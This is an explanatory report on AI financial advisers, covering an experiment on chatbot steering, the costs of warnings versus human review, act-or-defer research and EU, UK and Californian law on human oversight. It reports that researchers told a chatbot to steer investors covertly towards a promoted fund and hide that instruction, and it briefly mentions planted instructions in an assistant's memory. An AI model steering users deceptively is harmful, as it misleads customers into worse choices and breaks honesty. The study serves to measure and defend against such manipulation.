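The two funds are equal when *x* is 50. If she invests 30, A leaves 27.84 and B leaves 27.44, so A is better. If she invests 80, A leaves 75.84 and B leaves 76.44, so B is better. Whether the index rises or falls, it multiplies both results by the same number, so neither its growth nor her attitude to risk affects which fund is better.

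The real experiment used higher fees. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%, so fund A was cheaper for investments of up to 66 units and fund B was cheaper from 67. In each of six periods, participants received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence. They first decided how much to put into an index fund, from 15 to 100 units, and left the rest in an account that paid no interest. They saw the exact fees and chose a fund only after making that decision, so advice could affect their choice of fund but not the amount they invested.

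Greubel and colleagues ran the experiment online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, some of whom played the adviser or the bank. There were four main treatments:

- 300 investors chose without advice.
- 600 investors talked to a chatbot that the researchers introduced simply as an AI adviser.
- 600 investors talked to the same chatbot, introduced as their bank's. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the chatbot promoted.
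- 600 investors talked to another participant, an amateur adviser who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the adviser had to promote.

The researchers picked the promoted fund at random, so it was the better one about half the time. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave it the fees and the amount invested, and told it to steer the investor subtly towards the promoted fund and never reveal that instruction. When they asked the model for the better fund without telling it which to promote, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials.

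### How far the advice moved people

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot lowered this share by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund and raised it by 23.6 points when it promoted the better one. The table shows the results for each kind of adviser, including a smaller group of professionals that the researchers added as an exploratory test.

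| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Amateur human | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional human | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel out. A chatbot that promoted each fund half the time, at random, would leave about 61% of investors with the better one, slightly fewer than with no advice at all. Its skill at explaining fees would therefore not help investors on average.

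The neutral chatbot helped investors who usually chose wrongly on their own, but it also misled many who usually chose correctly. Among those who had invested 66 or less, for whom fund A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly without help, perhaps because many picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. When the chatbot promoted fund A, 74.4% chose correctly. Among those who had invested 67 or more, 87.7% chose correctly without help, but only 48.4% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, even though this group scored higher on financial literacy.

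Investors were fairly satisfied with the neutral chatbot even when it gave bad advice. They rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one, a statistically reliable difference. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt an audit, but a bank that looked only for dissatisfied customers would miss most of the bad advice.

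### What happened when the bank's interest was disclosed

Greubel and colleagues told investors using the bank's chatbot that the bank could gain from their choice, and expected this to make them more sceptical. The disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors using the bank's chatbot still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot. Salvi and colleagues (2026) also found that disclosure gave no significant protection in an experiment with sponsored books.

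Disclosure may still have an effect. The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of 4.0, so the data are compatible with a protective effect of up to about 9 points, though even that would have undone less than a third of the damage. The bank's name and the disclosure were also introduced together. If the name made the chatbot seem more reliable and the disclosure made it seem less so, the two effects could have offset each other.

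The disclosure also stated only that the bank might benefit, not by how much or from which fund. An investor who took it seriously might guess that the bank earned money from the fund its chatbot recommended, but she would still have to compare the fees herself to find out whether the fund was a bad choice. The experiment did not test a more specific notice, such as one stating that the bank earned more from fund A and that she would be better off with fund B.

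### Were the human advisers safer?

The amateur advisers had the same incentive as the bank but less influence than its chatbot. Compared with the chatbot, 9.9 points fewer investors chose the better fund when the amateurs promoted it, and 13.6 points more resisted when they promoted the worse fund. But the amateurs still did harm, lowering the share who chose the better fund from 63.7% without advice to 48.8%.

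The professionals' effect was closer to the chatbot's. They were people on the recruitment platform Prolific who gave their job as financial adviser, and they advised only 200 investors. When they promoted the worse fund, they harmed investors about as much as the two chatbots combined, with no statistically significant difference. Replacing a biased chatbot with a professional who earns a commission on the same product would not obviously help the customer.

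It is unclear why the chatbot was more persuasive than the amateurs. Investors sent similar numbers of messages to both, usually just one. The chatbot mentioned fees somewhat more often, but neither this nor its language style explained the gap. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9, with the adviser's identity hidden. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73, and in one analysis these scores accounted for most of the gap in success. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, so its ratings might have been biased towards its own style, but ratings by a different company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. Better arguments are a plausible explanation, but investors may also have trusted the AI label, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

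AI may not always be more persuasive than people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI about as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour. It also cites a later review of eight studies that found no significant difference overall. The chatbot may have had an unusual advantage here because the task required a fiddly comparison of fees that amateurs could struggle to explain.

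### From virtual funds to real savings

The chatbot probably had more influence in this experiment than it would have over a large, unhurried decision. At the experiment's fees and average index growth, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence. People might reasonably accept a chatbot's recommendation when so little money is at stake, even if they would carefully check one about a house deposit. The typical participant also finished the whole study in about 14 minutes, without time to sleep on the decision or a friend to consult. Because the funds were invented, participants couldn't look up their reputations or read independent reviews.

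But real fees can escape attention for the same reason. An extra charge of half a percentage point on £15,000 is £75 in the first year. Customers never get a bill for it, and the loss compounds over the decades. Schwab's customers had real money at stake and could see their cash every time they logged in, yet the arrangement lasted for years. Zac and Gal's chatbot also steered shoppers who were spending real money.

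The experiment also forced everyone to choose one of the two funds. A real customer can leave her money where it is, which protects her from a bad fund but may make her miss a good one. She can also return to the same assistant for years. Greubel and colleagues note that experience might make people either more discerning or more reliant on the assistant, and a single conversation cannot show which.

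The comparisons between advisers also have a weakness, because the researchers ran the treatments on different days instead of randomly assigning people among them. The groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region, although adjusting for these differences barely changed the results. The comparison between promoting the better fund and promoting the worse one is more reliable, because the fund each adviser promoted was chosen at random. It is also the most relevant comparison for steering, and it showed a gap of more than 50 points for both chatbots.

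With real savings, the effect would probably have the same direction but a different size. A bank's assistant would also have far more information about each customer than the chatbot in the experiment, which had only the amount each investor had decided to invest. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that relevant personal facts could make the steering stronger. But when an assistant cites a customer's records, she can check what it says, and she may spot a mistake about her own life more easily than one about fees.

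## When is a warning enough, and when should a person check first?

A bank can put a warning on every recommendation for almost nothing, but having an employee check recommendations costs money each time. The better choice depends on how often the software is wrong, how much a wrong recommendation can cost, how well the safeguard separates bad advice from good, and what the bank wants the safeguard to achieve.

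### What a safeguard is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person can play in an automated decision and criticises policymakers for rarely stating which one they want. The most obvious role is to correct errors. A reviewer may notice that the software used a wrong figure, or that advice that suits most people does not suit this person. The paper's example is software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one, much as the bank's advice is wrong for a saver who is about to buy a flat.

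A warning can lead to a correction if the customer responds by checking, but it also serves a separate purpose by letting her make an informed choice. If she knows that the assistant has no information about her plans and that the bank earns more from one fund than another, she can decide how much weight to give the advice. She may follow it anyway, and an experiment that counted errors would then record no effect, even though her choice was better informed. This argument only supports warnings that contain information she can use, and a notice that AI can make mistakes gives her little.

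Safeguards can also ensure that someone answers for the result. After a loss, the customer needs a person who can explain the recommendation and put it right. According to Crootof and colleagues, it may be legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if the reviewer had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An employee who has to approve 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, so blaming that employee for a mistake would be unfair. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having had real control, and "moral crumple zone" for a person whose blame protects the system and its makers, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against scapegoating reviewers, because the causes of failure are often outside their control.

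### Does a warning shift the blame to the customer?

The customer can also end up taking the blame for the software's errors. If a bank prints "check this before acting" under every recommendation, it can answer any complaint by pointing out that the customer did not check. But the bank chose the software and can measure its error rate, while the customer may have no practical way to test the advice.

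Age UK, a charity for older people, discussed scams that trick people into sending money in *The consumer standard of caution*, its response to a consultation by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. It argued that warnings alone should not determine whether a customer was negligent, because scammers are very good at persuading people to ignore warnings.

A firm can give a warning and still be liable for the loss, which is roughly how the UK's rules on payment scams work. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), a bank that wants to refuse reimbursement because a customer disregarded its warning must show that the customer was grossly negligent. It cannot use this exception if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance*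 (2023) adds that the bank must show its intervention was specific to that payment. The consumer organisation Which? wanted to go further and allow refusal only if the bank had met its own obligations and the customer's lapse had contributed significantly to the loss.

Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal called the liability argument "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason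 why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

Liability rules only partly answer the objection. The tribunal did not consider a warning, so a company that had displayed one might still argue that the customer was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot. Moffatt also waited 15 months from the first flight to the decision. Many customers would give up sooner over a few hundred dollars, particularly if an on-screen warning made them think the mistake was their own fault.

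### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can show when each safeguard is worth using. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *L* the customer's average loss from following a wrong one, and *B* the benefit she loses by dropping a good one. Suppose customers follow every recommendation unless a safeguard stops them.

A warning stops a share *w* of the wrong recommendations, but also a share *f* of the good ones. Human review costs *c* each time, catches a share *d* of the wrong recommendations and wrongly rejects a share *g* of the good ones. The average cost per recommendation is then:

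- no safeguard: *pL*
- warning: *p*(1 − *w*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB*
- review: *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*gB*

Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong and that dropping a good one costs the customer £100. The warning stops 10% of the wrong recommendations and 0.5% of the good ones. A review costs £15, catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the good ones. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real bank. They give the following costs per recommendation:

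| Loss from following wrong advice | No safeguard | Warning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £2.00 | £2.29 | £17.76 |
| £1,000 | £20.00 | £18.49 | £24.96 |
| £5,000 | £100.00 | £90.49 | £56.96 |

The warning stops one in ten wrong recommendations. Since 2% of recommendations are wrong, this saves 0.2% of *L* on average. The warning also leads customers to drop some good advice, which costs 49p, so it is worthwhile once *L* exceeds £245. Review saves a further 1% of *L* but costs £16.47 more than the warning, so it is the cheapest option when *L* is above £1,647. The warning is cheapest when *L* is between £245 and £1,647.

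The range in which a warning is the cheapest option depends heavily on *w*. If the warning stops only 5% of wrong recommendations, that range is about £490 to £1,497. If it stops none, it still costs 49p, so it is never worthwhile. Review then becomes cheaper than doing nothing at about £1,413. A bank that wrongly believed its warning stopped 10% of errors would therefore fail to review some recommendations that it should.

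A higher error rate makes both safeguards worthwhile at lower amounts. If 10% of recommendations were wrong, the warning would be worthwhile from £45 and review from £327. A bank could use different thresholds for different products if it knew how often its assistant was wrong about each.

For the savings customer, *L* has to include more than the change in the fund's value. Suppose she has a one-in-four chance of ending up £3,000 short of her deposit, and otherwise comes to no harm. Her average loss is £750, which is in the range for a warning. If the shortfall would also make her lose the flat and keep renting, at a cost of £5,000, her average loss is £2,000, which is in the range for review.

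But a reviewer who sees only her account history can't catch this error (*d* is zero), so the £15 spent on review would be wasted. A conversation with an adviser would work but cost more. Asking her in the app when she will need the money would be cheaper than either.

The calculation also adds costs that different people bear. The bank pays for the reviewer, while the customer bears the loss unless the bank has to compensate her. Suppose the bank ignores the benefit of good advice and expects to compensate one in ten of the customers who lose money. Review would then save the bank money, compared with a warning, only when the customer's loss exceeded £15,000. If the bank had to compensate everyone in full, the threshold would be £1,500. Decisions such as *Moffatt* therefore give firms a financial reason to check.

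The calculation also leaves out the value of informed choice and of having someone accountable for the result. A notice that changes nobody's decision could still be justified because customers are entitled to the information, but the firm would then need another safeguard to reduce errors.

### Machines that refuse to answer

Researchers in pattern recognition, which covers software that sorts inputs into categories, have studied a similar trade-off for decades. In 1970, Chow published a rule for when such software should refuse to classify an input. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and *k* for a refusal, the software should answer only when it assigns the most likely category a probability above 1 − *k*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that lets the penalty for refusal vary from case to case.

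If a refusal is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the system should answer when the probability that its answer is correct is above 80%. It only has to determine whether the probability is above that threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that can either act or pass the decision to a person. The model should pass the decision on when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). If a review costs £15 and an error costs £750, the model should pass on any decision it has less than a 98% chance of getting right.

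This version assumes that the person always gets the decision right. For the fallible reviewer in the bank example, review is cheaper than no safeguard when

*p* > (*c* + *gB*) / (*dL* + *gB*)

If a wrong recommendation would lose £750, review is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds about 3.8%, compared with 2% for a perfect reviewer. The software should therefore send fewer cases to less reliable reviewers.

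Later work, known as learning to defer, takes the person's ability into account. This method trains the predictor together with the rule for handing cases to a person, according to *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026). The software can then learn to keep a difficult case if the person would probably do even worse.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to fraud detection, where missing a fraud and blocking an honest payment have different costs. The method estimates how likely the human analysts are to make a mistake, then allocates cases to minimise the total cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The paper tests it with teams of nine simulated analysts. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for the same kind of research, contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Tests with simulated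 analysts can compare methods of allocating cases, but they are not evidence that real analysts catch fraud.

A firm may find it easier to set a limit on wrong actions than to estimate every cost. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turns such a limit into a rule for when a group of language models should act and when it should defer to a person. On the test sets where the system acted, its wrong actions reached only 9–12% of the limit, and on difficult sets it deferred. The guarantee that wrong actions stay within the limit depends on stated assumptions, which a firm would have to check for its own customers.

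### Why the model's confidence is not enough

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the software is to be wrong. Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it is not optimal when they contain errors. The model's own confidence is easy to obtain, but it is often a poor estimate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass it to a person. They inferred the models' confidence from these choices and compared it with the models' accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in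 one group of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of decisions about toxic comments.

The models also differed in how much risk they took. GPT-5-mini sent half of its decisions to a reviewer when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, sent half when its accuracy was about 91%. A bank that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its reviewers.

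GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and passing the case to a person 64.7% of the time. This rose to 87.1% when the researchers told it that a mistake was four times as bad as passing the case on and let it reason for longer. After further training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored almost 100% when the prompt included an accuracy figure for the type of case, and about 84% when it didn't. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a bank would still have to test them on its own recommendations.

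Manipulation is a harder problem, because the model may not be uncertain about a manipulated recommendation. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model cannot separate the possible answers, from novel cases, which are unlike its training data. It classes deliberately misleading inputs as novel. Many common models learn only how inputs relate to answers, so they can flag ambiguous cases but cannot measure whether an input is unusual.

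Even a good detector of unusual inputs could miss a falsified risk tolerance in a customer's file, because it looks like that of thousands of other customers. The false entry may even make the model more confident, because it removes the conflict between a cautious investor and a fund full of shares. Steering by the provider is no easier to detect this way. In the study by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot that promoted the worse fund could identify the better one.

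A bank therefore needs triggers for human review that do not depend on the model's assessment of its own answer. The amount of money is the simplest, because a larger amount usually means a larger possible loss. Whether the action can be reversed matters for the same reason. If the customer can cancel a £5,000 purchase within two weeks for a £20 fee, an error that she notices in time costs her £20, but she may never recover a £5,000 transfer to a fraudster.

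A new payee is a sign that error or manipulation is more likely than usual. Global Reg Hub's *Financial Crime*, an unsigned compliance guide, lists new payees among the signs of payment fraud, along with payments much larger than the customer usually makes. The guide is a weak source, but the reasoning is sound. Someone who has planted an instruction in an assistant's memory can influence its recommendation and explanation, but cannot easily change the bank's record of whom the customer has paid before.

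A bank can also use these triggers to decide when to interrupt. Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* describes recommendations from research for the Payment Systems Regulator to use pauses and extra checks when the signs of risk are strong, and to avoid overusing warnings. A person also needs time to check. Tenet Law's *The FOS and interpretation of gross negligence* describes a change to UK rules that lets banks delay a payment for up to four working days if they suspect fraud by a third party.

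A fraudster who knows the threshold can split a large transfer into small ones, so the bank should add up payments over time. It could also review a random sample of recommendations below the threshold, so that staying under it doesn't guarantee avoiding review.

Other harms are too small per customer to justify checking each case. Betterment's less frequent scanning, for example, cost each affected customer little but added up to a large sum. Checking the new schedule once against the company's advertising would have been well worth the expense. When errors or steering affect every account in the same way, a person should review the rule behind the recommendations.

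### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 recommendations a day, and ten reviewers can each check 40, so together they cover 4% of the total. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, there are 200 errors. Reviewers who picked cases at random would see about eight of them and catch about five, so they need a way to choose which cases to check.

The riskiest answer may be one that the reviewer cannot fix. Instead of ranking answers by risk alone, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk Is Not Review Value* to multiply the risk of an error by its seriousness and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divide by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 20% of the total.

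With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, at least 60% of the errors would go unchecked, and both ranking methods came close to that minimum. But ranking by risk alone left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 71.6% for ranking by the value of review. Ranking by value selected about 102 errors that could be fixed from the available evidence, while ranking by risk selected about 43.

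Despite the improvement, more of the serious errors went unreviewed. In one breakdown, the new ranking selected most of the wrong numbers for review but none of the answers that overstated how widely a claim applied. A bank that used it might correct many wrong fund charges but never review the case of the saver with the unrecorded flat. The test also used fixed rules instead of human reviewers, and its error rate was far higher than a bank could tolerate.

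When the queue is full, a review also costs more than the reviewer's pay, because checking one recommendation means leaving another unchecked. If that raises *c* from £15 to £45, the threshold above which review is worthwhile rises from £1,647 to £4,647.

Rushing reviews does not solve the problem. Suppose reviewers spend half as long on each case. This halves the cost of each check to £7.50, but it also halves the share of errors they catch to 30%. The threshold for review rises to about £2,243 because reviewers now miss most of the bad recommendations and still reject some good ones.

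## What does the law require?

The law makes some safeguards compulsory, so a firm cannot decide on all of them by comparing costs. Its duties depend on what it sells and on whether its software advises customers or makes decisions about them. Someone whose loan application a bank rejects can therefore have much stronger rights than someone who followed the same bank's bad advice about a fund.

### Access to a person

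People in the EU can sometimes insist on speaking to a person before they sign up for a financial service online. This right comes from *Directive (EU) 2023/2673 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers financial contracts made at a distance, such as through an app or by phone. A directive takes effect through national laws. According to the European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023), member states had to pass theirs by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026. If a government is late, customers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank.

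Article 16d, in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires a firm to explain a contract well enough for the customer to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. If the firm uses online tools, she can request and obtain "human intervention" before she signs, in the same language as the contract information. The directive's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, list chatbots and robo-advice as examples of such tools and add that the help must be free and available during the firm's business hours. After signing, she can ask for a person only in justified cases, such as a renewal, major difficulties or a need for further explanation of the terms.

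This right is closer to human consultation than to human review. The customer can talk to a person, but the directive does not require that person to check the recommendation or have the power to change it. The customer also has to know that she can ask. Article 16a lists 23 kinds of information that a firm must supply before the contract, including how to cancel and where to complain, but not the right to speak to a person.

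The right usually applies only at the start of a relationship. A customer could ask for a person when she opened a bank account, but not each time the bank's AI agent proposed a transfer from it. She might have the right again when she first added the agent, because the recitals treat some new features of an account as additional contracts.

Other EU laws that have their own rules on explaining a product, such as those on investments, insurance and mortgages, take priority over the directive. If the savings customer lived in Dublin and her bank's assistant recommended the same fund, investment law would govern the explanation. The directive's duty to explain would probably not apply, and neither would the right to reach a person, which is in the same article. She also could not cancel the purchase under the directive, because its 14-day right to withdraw excludes fund units and other products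 whose price moves with the market.

However, investment law does address the mistake in her case. Under Article 54 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a firm that gives investment advice must assess whether the investment is suitable for the client. Where relevant, it must find out how long the client wants to hold the investment and what the money is for. Under the same article, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment. The UK kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU, so a bank there that gave the customer personal investment advice should have asked a question that revealed the flat.

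Since April 2026, UK firms with the right permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting a product designed for a group of customers with similar characteristics. This is different from personal advice of the kind described above, and the firm does not have to assess each customer fully. A bank could more easily miss the flat if it offered the fund to everyone with two years of untouched savings.

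EU borrowers have a stronger right to human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and many buy-now-pay-later plans, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, applicants can demand human intervention if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell them about this right.

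The loan applicant therefore gets human review as well as a conversation. Her right applies even if an employee made the final decision, as long as the assessment involved automated processing. The directive also requires lenders to tell customers when a personalised offer is based on such processing, and bans them from using health records and other especially sensitive data to assess whether someone can repay.

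Shoppers have less protection. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the European Commission's review of consumer law found no general right to insist on a person when dealing with a company's chatbot. The rights of an EU customer therefore vary with the product:

| What the customer buys online | Right to a person | 14 days to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account | Yes, before signing | Yes |
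| Investment fund | Probably not | No |
| Personal loan of €10,000 | Yes, if the lender assesses her automatically | Yes |
| Clothes | No general right | Usually |

UK law has no counterpart to the right in the distance contracts directive. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to aim for good outcomes for customers, but lets them decide when a person is necessary. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm whose chatbot used a regularly updated list of signs of vulnerability to identify customers who might need a human adviser. This could help customers who would not think to ask for a person, but it would miss someone like the savings customer, who shows no sign of vulnerability.

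### Decisions made by software

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A firm can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises them, or if she has given explicit consent. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health records and other sensitive data.

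Article 22 does not normally cover advice. When the bank's assistant recommends a fund, the customer makes the decision, even if she presses a button without reading the screen. An AI agent that moves her savings on its own comes closer to making a decision about her, but she would probably have agreed to this in a contract. She could then use the safeguards that come with the contract exception, but she could not stop the bank from offering the service.

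Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee give token approval to every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines still left uncertainty about cases in which one company produced a score and another made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU decided such a case on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

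The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result properly, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender would not know in detail how the agency had calculated the score.

The court did not set a percentage for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Suppose one lender's staff reject 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, and another's reject 55 after looking at payslips and savings. The first lender's practice resembles the one in the case, while the second's is harder to classify. A score that a firm describes as advice can therefore count as an automated decision if its reviewers rely on it too heavily. However, the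 judgment concerned a lender's decision about an applicant, so it does not obviously extend to a customer who draws strongly on advice when making her own decision.

On 27 February 2025, the same court held that people subject to an automated decision can ask for a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court was interpreting Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

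A company cannot satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been €300 a month higher. She could then check whether the lender had recorded her income correctly and decide whether to contest the refusal.

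A company cannot withhold an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The authority or court then decides what the customer sees, which may not be everything.

The ruling's emphasis on the procedure actually used matters for language models. In Ross and Lo's tests, most of the models gave far more weight to a client's stated risk tolerance than to her investment timeline. If Article 22 covered such a recommendation, an explanation that presented the timeline as a major reason would be inadequate, even if it sounded reasonable. A firm could not safely send the customer the model's own explanation without first testing what had affected the recommendation.

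The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would list the circumstances in which a firm may make solely automated decisions. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify automated decisions, but would still have to offer human intervention afterwards. The proposal has no effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

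The UK has already replaced its version, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with four new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms can now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a health insurer has less freedom than a lender that uses only bank transactions.

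The UK rules treat a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Clicking "approve" without considering the case would not be enough. The Act allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful, but it does not specify how much time or which documents a reviewer needs. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them.

The EU's AI Act will regulate some of these systems more closely. It classes software as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. The developer must design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, guard against relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. The firm that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

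These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Guides written before the amendment still give the old date.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives a person the right to have the firm explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a lender could not avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

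However, investment recommendations are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. When the postponed duties start, the Act will require a bank to have trained people oversee software that decides whether a customer can borrow £15,000, but not an assistant that recommends investing the same amount. Investment law may still require the bank to check the advice.

### Warnings and screens

California requires a general warning on some medical messages. AB 3030, a law in force since 1 January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include instructions for contacting a person and a notice that AI generated the message. The notice goes at the start of a letter or email, stays on the screen throughout an online chat, and comes at both the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments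 and bills are exempt.

A clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law therefore requires either a warning or human review. This makes sense if the reviewer catches most errors, because a warning on a properly checked message might lead patients to doubt sound advice. But if a hurried glance counts as review, patients lose the warning and get almost no protection from errors in its place.

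The notice does not have to state that the message may be wrong or which part is doubtful. Its most useful part may be the instructions for contacting a person, because the patient can then mention a symptom missing from her record.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more strictly. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The rules apply when the technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. To avoid them, a business needs a person who:

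- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision

AB 3030 requires a licensed professional to read the message, whereas the privacy regulations require the reviewer to do an analysis and have the power to act on it, so a firm could meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a doctor who only glances at each message would struggle to meet the analysis requirement.

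If a business has no such person, it must generally notify consumers before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain the decision on request. It can sometimes refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Significant decisions are those about providing or denying financial services, housing, education, jobs or health care, so the rules don't cover a shop's recommendation of a coat. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law and medical privacy laws already cover, so many of the banking and medical records in this field fall outside the stricter test.

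In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement of the duties for high-risk systems did not affect it. A customer who already knows that her bank's assistant is a chatbot learns nothing from such a notice.

Under the EU's distance contracts directive, a firm that has personalised a price by automated decision-making must tell the customer before she enters the contract. It must also warn her about special risks, such as a price that depends on financial markets, and tell her that past performance does not predict future performance. If a product has its own EU rules on information, those rules apply instead. According to the recitals, simply repeating the required information may not be an adequate explanation.

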